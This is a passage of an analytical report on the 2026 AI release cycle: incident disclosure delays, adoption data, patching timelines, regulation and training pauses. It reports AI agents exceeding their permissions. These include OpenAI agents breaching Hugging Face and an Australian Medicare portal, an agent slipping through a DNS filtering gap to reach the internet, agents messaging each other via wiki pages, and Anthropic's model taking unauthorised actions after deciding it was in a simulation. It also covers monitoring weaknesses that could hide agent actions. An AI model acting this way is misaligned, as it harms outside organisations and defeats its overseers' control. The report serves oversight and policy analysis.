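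According to The Decoder, METR has said that a complete investigation could take weeks or months, because investigators should trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies deal with the causes. METR also suggested narrower investigations that would establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings when it published its report.

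OpenAI published the analysis 48 days after releasing GPT-5.6, which left outsiders eight days to read it before the Astra rollout began. OpenAI had 45 days between the discovery that it was responsible and the rollout, which is long enough to adjust post-training and safeguards. By the time of the discovery, it was probably too late to change Astra's pretraining, since Axios reports that OpenAI was already testing a model from the Astra family on 19 July.

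### The Medicare portal: 54 days to notice, 29 to tell

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

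Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June and that OpenAI told the government on 10 September. Those dates are 84 days apart, but the first is in American time and the second in Australian time, so the lag was 83 days when measured in a single time zone.

For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know about the breach. It discovered this only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened and about a month after the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI could therefore have used the lesson before it released Astra, but it took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and Astra was already out by then.

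According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give the affected agencies a complete account, but should have shared its first findings sooner. It did disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack early, in July, weeks before it could explain the agents' behaviour, but it had less choice because that attack was already public.

The wait gave others more time to find and use the same weakness. The flawed portal stayed online until the evening of 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach. Five of those days came after OpenAI's email, which went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later and needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it on 24 September, according to Information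 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days before the announcement.

### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside systems during cybersecurity tests since April. Over the same period it had released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, the last six days before the disclosure. In one of the incidents that came to light in late July, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

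By the start of September, Anthropic had an explanation. Mythos 5 had first assumed that it was in a simulation, and it kept that belief after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning" and also found the model willing to take harmful actions to finish its task. Like OpenAI, Anthropic saw its reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem. It asked METR for an outside review and promised more detail.

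About a month passed between Anthropic's disclosure and its explanation, close to the five weeks OpenAI needed. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that developers can reach a first serious explanation before their next main-line release. However, Anthropic also releases other flagships in between, so the average gap between releases is less than a month by Sullivan's count. Without knowing when Anthropic first noticed the breaches, outsiders can't tell whether it took the three to four months before the disclosure to find them or found them sooner and waited to disclose them.

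Whether Google disclosed its May incident before releasing its next model depends on whether its cheap Flash models count. Google confirmed the incident around 19 September, and between the incident and the confirmation it released at least two of these models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. Its next generation began with Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, more than three weeks after the confirmation.

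### Searching for older incidents

OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity found many more cases. The company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and that OpenAI expected it to take months. If the review finds an incident late, the lag between the incident and OpenAI's response will be long, however quickly the company then acts.

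People outside OpenAI found some of the activity. Agents had created pages on a German wiki to exchange messages, and moderators started deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who investigated concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down, but Fortune reported that the company apparently chose not to disclose the episode. If the researchers are right, the remaining delay was in telling the public, not in detecting or stopping the problem. Two days after that report, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, between May and July.

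OpenAI has since promised to disclose incidents faster. In September an Australian official quoted a news report that the company would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, according to the tabled documents reported by Information Age. That would be much faster than the 29 days in the Medicare case, provided OpenAI doesn't take long to decide when an incident is ready.

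The five cases in the table are a small and unusual sample, because it can include only incidents that someone has made public. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denied that it systematically neglected safety and said the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem all large developers face. The table makes the typical lag look too long if developers fix minor incidents quickly and never mention them, and too short if some incidents haven't been noticed yet.

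Four of the five cases also happened during internal training or testing, so they don't show how fast developers learn from public use. The one fault in a publicly released product had by far the shortest lag. Findings from a test also may not apply to the released model. For example, when OpenAI repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

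### Did the findings change later models?

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also paused some training and, as Axios reported, delayed the release of Astra. The analysis came out before Astra partly because of that delay. If OpenAI had released its next model 28 days after GPT-5.6, matching its shortest gap between main-line releases since GPT-5, the analysis would have come out 20 days after the release.

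The new monitoring rules address the failures of May and June. OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests, and of Astra-class models whenever they use tools at all. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own summary, the pause is left to staff and fully automatic shutdown is a goal.

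OpenAI also changed its training. It started rewarding models for recognising broken or impossible tasks and for stopping safely, and built exercises to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. It said in August that much of this work was already going into its next generation of models. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, which is consistent with the new training having worked, although the two models differ in many other ways.

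Anthropic's remedies included a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Nolan. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Opus 5.5, released 54 days after the disclosure, stayed within boundaries better than earlier models in Anthropic's own tests. AISI also drew on recent incidents when it built its new test for Astra.

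Not all the remedies worked. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training again. It then had teams of agents attack its defences, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

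## Can users, institutions and lawmakers adapt between releases?

Developers who build software on AI models often switch to a new one within weeks, but most other adaptation is slower than the release cycle. Firms take years to adopt AI, software owners take months to repair known flaws, and the European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it against developers of general-purpose models. The data on fast adaptation mostly measures how quickly people change tools, which is easier than learning what can go wrong with them.

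### Developers who build on the models

In November 2026, Cawley reported a half-life of six weeks for models on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that lets applications send requests to many companies' models. This means a model loses half its share of the gateway's traffic in that time. If the share kept falling at that rate, a quarter of the original share would remain after 12 weeks and about 5% after six months.

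Vercel also found, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, that use of a model peaks within a month of its release, and that three in four teams that used it move to another within a month of that peak. Of the teams that moved, four in five went to a newer version and six in ten changed developer, so at least four in ten did both. Models less than two months old now get most of the traffic, up from less than three in ten requests.

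As Clubic points out, people use the gateway mainly because it makes changing models easy, so frequent switching there is unsurprising. A model's share can also halve without anyone leaving it if total traffic grows and the new traffic goes to other models.

Teams don't always switch to a stronger model. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 reduced their use of it in August 2026, and that Opus 5 gained more of those teams than any other model. Opus 5 was newer and cost about half as much per token, but it was less capable overall.

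*State of AI Engineering*, a report by the software-monitoring company Datadog, draws on records from more than a thousand customers and concludes that teams add new models quickly but retire old ones slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organisations in its first month. But in March 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o's release, 22% of organisations still used it, and it appeared in more of the recorded requests than any other model.

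The two findings conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Vercel measures each model's share of traffic, while Datadog measures the percentage of organisations that use a model at all. A company that moves nine tenths of its work to a new model therefore still counts as a user of the old one. This difference doesn't explain why GPT-4o also led in requests. Many of Datadog's customers had probably built something that worked and saw no reason to change it.

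Keeping old models creates extra work, because the same instructions can produce different results in each one. More than 70% of the organisations Datadog studied use at least three models. If a company uses six models and each gets a successor every 56 days, OpenAI's recent average, it has a new version to evaluate about every nine days.

Developers may also be losing interest in the newest models. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported such a shift in October 2026. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* cites figures from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense software, showing that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August 2026 to 45% at the start of September. *Model release exhaustion* (Tunguz, 2026) found that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes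 requests to many models, went to models that weren't state of the art. The six most popular of these had about 77% of the performance of the best models, at 2.5% of the price of Fable 5.

However, the Ramp figures end just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two days after Vercel added Astra to its gateway, it accounted for a third of spending there on OpenAI's models, although it cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers will evidently still pay for a new model when they think the improvement is worth it. For the rest of their work, a cheaper model is good enough, and they can ignore many releases without losing much.

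### Firms

The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. At their average pace for 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have released about 13 major models in that time.

Adoption is much higher among Ramp's customers but is growing at a similar speed. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* puts it at 55.9% in September 2026, up 0.62 percentage points in a month, and suggests that growth will now have to come from heavier use rather than new customers. According to Ramp, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so statistics based on tokens or dollars mostly describe a few heavy users. Most firms may be adapting far more slowly.

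Firms may also need longer to reorganise work around an AI tool than to install it, and the tool will have changed several times in the meantime. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

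Choosing between models has become tiring and expensive. According to Axios, a company that chooses badly may pay millions of dollars for a model that is out of date within the quarter, and its staff may spend hours learning a tool that soon becomes obsolete. In *The AI colander*, Tunguz estimates that even the models with the most loyal users keep only about 40% of them after five months, compared with roughly 90% for an ordinary software company.

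Companies can cope with frequent releases by limiting what they compare. Shagun Ohri, who runs the AI company Thundercat, told Mint that her team asks which capability has become materially better and whether it improves their work. This test can let a company dismiss most releases in an afternoon. It works well for deciding what to buy but is less useful for noticing new risks, because a model that is no better at a company's own work may still have become better at breaking into the company's systems.

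### Individuals and the loss of GPT-4o

Individuals struggle to adapt partly because their skills and plans lose value. Srijan A, a software developer in Bengaluru, told Mint that he could once plan with reasonable confidence around a job that needed five engineers for six months, but two model releases later, one or two people might be able to do it. He now works in shorter cycles and tries to be less attached to any technical decision. In a survey of more than 1,200 office workers cited in ITPro's *AI Fatigue*, 71% said that new AI tools appear faster than they can learn to use them. WalkMe, which published the survey, sells software that helps people learn other software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

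People can ignore a new model only while the old one is still available. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without advance notice. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and described losing it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

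On 29 January 2026, OpenAI made its second attempt to retire GPT-4o, announcing that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day by then. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

Users had fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, much less than the average gap between OpenAI's releases, but the model's first withdrawal had already warned them. Counting from that withdrawal, they had 190 days to adjust, and nearly all of them stopped using it in that time. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the programming interface had even longer, which is why it could still receive the most requests in Datadog's data in March, after its retirement from ChatGPT.

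The episode is good evidence for one part of the case for iterative deployment. Before August 2025, OpenAI had underestimated how attached people were to a particular model, and it learned this from their reaction. It then said that the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1's personality and the controls that let users adjust it. OpenAI had therefore learned the lesson in time to apply it to the next model in its main line, which came out about three months after GPT-5.

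But the users may have wanted something that wasn't good for them. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and the warmth that people missed may also have made some of them dependent on the model. OpenAI learned within days that users wanted GPT-4o back, but it would take much longer to learn whether the model was good for them, and complaints are poor evidence on that question.

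### Defenders and the open-weight lag

The deadline for people who protect computer systems depends on how soon open-weight models match closed ones. When a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, first becomes good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the developer can limit who uses that ability. Once an open-weight model can do the same, its developer can no longer limit who uses it, and users can train away its safeguards. Defenders have roughly the time between these two events to repair the flaws that such models can find.

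A common estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Two estimates for Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight models, are longer. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, found in May 2026 that Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put the gap at six to nine months.

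The lag of open-weight models also isn't constant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap in scores widened from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. A gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, but the widening suggests that open-weight models have not been steadily catching up.

Fixing a known software flaw takes time. The developer has to write a patch, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, found that software companies took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined serious flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch became available, and 8% were still unfixed after a year.

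These figures add up to about 107 days from the discovery of a flaw until half of the repairs are done. If open-weight models are four months behind, defenders who find the flaw on the first day finish half the repairs about two weeks before those models catch up. If the lag is eight months, they have more than four months to spare, though some systems will still be unrepaired. The calculation is rough because the two studies cover different flaws, and AI may change both figures. AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but it could also find so many flaws at once that the people who check and install patches can't keep up.

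More frequent releases of closed models don't give defenders more time. If open-weight models lag by four months, OpenAI would release two more models in that time at its recent average gap of 56 days. Each could find flaws that the previous one had missed, while defenders were still repairing the first set. Early access lets defenders start sooner, but it doesn't stop open-weight developers from catching up.

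### Lawmakers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when OpenAI's newest generation was GPT-3. The proposal regulated AI by its intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and negotiators agreed on rules for such models in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out 32 days later.

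American states have acted faster, but with narrower laws. An Illinois law signed in August 2024 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and requires them to tell staff when they use it in decisions such as hiring. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

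The table counts new generations by whole version numbers, as before. The European figures for Anthropic and Google include the first Claude and the first Gemini.

| Law | Period | Days | New generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal to enforcement over general-purpose models | 1,929 | 2, 5 and 3 |
| EU AI Act | Entry into force to that enforcement | 731 | 1, 2 and 2 |
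| Illinois, AI in employment | Signature to effect (1 January 2026) | 510 | 1, 1 and 2 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signature to effect (1 January 2027) | About 375 | 1, 1 and 1 so far |

Part of this delay is deliberate. Lawmakers allowed 731 days, 38% of the European total, between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement so that companies and regulators could prepare. A shorter period would help the law keep up with the models but give the people who must comply with it less time to prepare.

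The delay matters most when something goes wrong before a law takes effect. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident. All four of the 2026 incidents discussed in the previous section, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, happened after the law was signed but before the date it takes effect. Some of them may not have met the law's definition, but OpenAI waited 29 days before telling the Australian government, which is the kind of delay a reporting deadline is meant to prevent.

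A law can stay current through several generations of models if its rules don't depend on particular ones. The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, rather than naming models such as GPT-3 or GPT-5. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, and a duty to report incidents can apply to any model. The EU had to add a new part to its proposal once, when general-purpose chatbots didn't fit a law organised by intended use, but it didn't have to start again for each new version. The threshold may become outdated sooner than the duties, because developers now get large improvements from methods that add little to training compute.

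Governments can act within days if they don't wait for legislation. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Hashim (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that officials would approve access customer by customer during the preview. Broad release followed about two weeks later. Hashim welcomed the intervention but noted that the government had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Those standards take longer to write than an emergency decision takes to make, and they are still needed afterward.

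### Does using AI teach people its risks?

Altman's argument for iterative deployment assumes that people and institutions adapt partly by using AI, and Lehane's call for the rest of society to become more resilient would leave even more of the adapting to them. The switching data supports a modest version of Altman's assumption, since developers notice when a model is better, cheaper or more annoying than the last and quickly act on it. But Vercel's figures only record where requests go, so they don't show whether a team checked what the new model does with confidential data, or whether anyone limited what it could do without permission.

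People learn most from using a model about things that happen often and affect them directly. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and an employee gives it 20 tasks a day. Over 56 days and 1,120 tasks, the employee has about an 11% chance of encountering the problem. Most users would conclude that the model is safe before the next one arrived. A developer or regulator could detect such rare harms in reports from thousands of users, but only if someone collected those reports.

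Many harms also fall on people who aren't using the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not its own, and its staff could not have prepared for 41 compromised servers by using ChatGPT.

Defenders of frequent releases can argue that rare, large changes would be worse. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, users would have received 13 months of progress at once. With six models in between, they could adjust their expectations gradually. This is plausible for capabilities, though the steps have been uneven. The GPT-4o protest also fits the argument, since OpenAI had suddenly replaced a model that people had known for 15 months.

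A small gain in capability can still bring large changes in behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only one point higher than its predecessor on Epoch AI's index, too small a gain to warn users of the changes that came with it. Jordamøn (2026), in *The AI Landscape*, found that within 24 hours of the release users were complaining that the model had become worse at creative writing, conversational warmth and web research. Anthropic had also changed how the model divides text into tokens, so typical English work used 12 to 18% more tokens and cost more, even where the results improved.

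The other good argument for frequent releases is that many lessons carry over from one model to the next. A company that has learned to keep a person in charge of payments, restrict an agent's access and test new models on its own past cases can do the same with every later model, and a school that sets more exams in the classroom can keep doing so. These habits take months to establish but remain useful after each new release, so an institution can be several releases behind and still be reasonably well prepared.

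How long a lesson lasts depends on whether it concerns AI models in general or the faults of a particular one. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve very hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. A team that had stopped writing detailed instructions because earlier models didn't need them would have to start again.

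## What have developers and governments done to gain more time?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back finished models and postponed a new pretraining run, and the US government asked OpenAI to slow one release. Most of the delays whose length is known lasted between eleven days and six weeks, though Anthropic held one model back for about four months. Engineers used the time to fix security problems and test models, but the public saw little change in the pace of releases, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both coming out in November. Nearly all the delays were voluntary, and outsiders can't check how long most of them lasted.

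| Where the time is added | Measure | Length | Reason given | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Higher standard for security and alignment | None visible yet |
| During training | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning in August | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; signs of Critical cyber capability in Astra | Later release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios |
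| During training | OpenAI pauses training and tool use in September | Up to 11 days | An agent reached the live internet | GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out anyway |
| Before release | Anthropic holds Claude Mythos | About four months, February to June | Anthropic's own decision | Later release |
| Before release | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a preview | About two weeks | Request from the US government | Broad release on 9 July |
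| Before release | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No general release | The model didn't meet safety standards | One release fewer |
| Before release | Anthropic holds new frontier models | Open-ended | Anthropic wants to detect misuse better | None visible by early December |
| Before use in AI research | Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | AI may soon be able to build its successor | No direct effect |

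### Before training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company could then provide. Amodei denied that the delay was caused by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern about one (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

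A delay before training starts gives developers time to put security in place before there are any weights to steal. Thieves who copy a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer fixes afterwards. The delay is also the last chance to apply lessons about pretraining data to the coming run.

Anthropic has reassigned staff as well as changing its schedule. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that the company is transferring more than 100 others. Some of them lead capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number is hard to judge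 without knowing how many of the problems were serious. The transfers may matter more than the six-week pause, because they would keep slowing capabilities work after January.

The delay applies to one training run. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei writes in a note to the essay that this research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The announcement does not rule out post-training Anthropic's existing base models. Because models are released months after pretraining starts, any effect on the public may not appear until well into 2027.

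Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but AI capability advances little in that time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than the average gain from one of OpenAI's recent releases. A six-week delay can therefore erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while giving a legislature almost no extra time.

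### During training

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says that run restarted on 28 August, six days before the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the run probably contributed little or nothing to the model customers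 received.

The new safeguards continue to take computing power and time after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, and said that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many training and testing jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to safer environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which is a sensible use of a pause because it lets researchers study the model before others resume making it more capable.

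Anthropic slowed some of its own training in the same weeks. In a 31 August post, it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after discovering that its models had breached outside systems.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident in September. An agent in a training run had to identify facts about a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

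Reports give different dates for the start of the pause. An early Reuters report by Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report gives 20 September. OpenAI's later post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, dates the restart to 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the restart came 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start on 20 September. The Reuters date is probably a typo for 20 September. A later Reuters version in The Straits Times says only "September".

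OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run, and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had announced that decision by 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between six and 11 days. Pausing training doesn't stop a company from releasing models it has already trained, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September, two days after the incident.

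During those days, OpenAI learned that the agents it sent to attack its own defences could find ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not issued a new version, so the exercise helped people outside OpenAI too. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

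### Between training and release

Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos longer than any of its other models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". METR and AISI tested versions of the model in that time. Four months is longer than any of the incident analyses discussed above took, but far too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

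GPT-5.6 had a shorter wait. At the White House's request in June, selected users previewed it for about two weeks. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 had set the precedent, as Hashim's title, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, suggests. Google also let cyber defenders use Gemini 4 Carbon before everyone else. These previews give selected users a head start, but two weeks is only a small part of the time organisations need to install security patches.

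The clearest case of a developer giving up a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

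Along with its pretraining delay, Anthropic announced a broader hold on releases. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company won't make new frontier models generally available until it is better at flagging misuse. Tech Trenches describes the hold more narrowly, as covering some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which are smaller models that check users' requests and the responses they get. Under the narrower hold, Anthropic could still release a cheaper or slightly better version of what it already sells.

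### Before a model helps to build the next one

A company may use a model to help develop its successor before releasing it to customers. Delaying the release gives the public more time but doesn't slow this work. Anthropic has therefore started experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

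Amodei wants Congress to impose a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. The wait is meant to address full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor with no human involvement and the successor does the same. He thinks current models can't do this but may be able to soon, and he calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Freedom Bunker reports that he compares his proposal to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which limit the chain reaction by absorbing some of the neutrons.

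How much a wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, because researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model makes research 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets researchers back 2.8 days. A 90-day wait would set them back 18 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same 90-day wait would set them back 81 days. The rule therefore delays research only a little while AI is a modest help, but much more once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a limit.

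Fourteen days, about what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, is enough to run existing tests. Sixty days would also allow an investigation as long as OpenAI's into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published its full analysis 46 days after the attack began.

The effect of a 60-day wait depends on which models trigger it. OpenAI's main-line releases after GPT-5 came 56 days apart on average. If each one triggered a wait, the next model would usually arrive before the wait ended, so researchers could rarely use OpenAI's newest model to improve capabilities. According to Diario TI, the proposal covers models that are much more capable than earlier ones, which would exempt most point releases. A developer could then avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. A law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that had to wait, not with its immediate predecessor.

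### Agreements and proposed laws

The idea of slowing down together had spread among AI workers before either of Amodei's essays. More than 1,100 of them, according to a Bloomberg headline in The AI Daily Brief, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone could sign it while opposing a slowdown today, because it requests only the ability to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given place. The group had earlier published a plan that began with international coordination, but now thinks it may be better to begin with American regulation.

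*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for a slowdown. Amodei had become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough and that developers had to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in every company, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and coordinating with China while continuing to control chip exports. The White House has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

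Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. They can start learning about a model while the company is still training it, instead of waiting for a short testing window before release, so they gain time without lengthening the schedule. Anthropic committed to the idea on its own, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the access has in practice fallen short of an employee's because even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect.

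On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluation. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could make delays easier to check if the auditors publish their findings, but by itself it doesn't give anyone more time.

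Amodei's second essay proposes legislation based on five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
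- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to build the next one.
- Regulators could block models that pass a capability threshold unless safety has improved to match.

The last principle needs a way to measure capability, and Amodei gives no values for his thresholds. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing thresholds on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity on that text is

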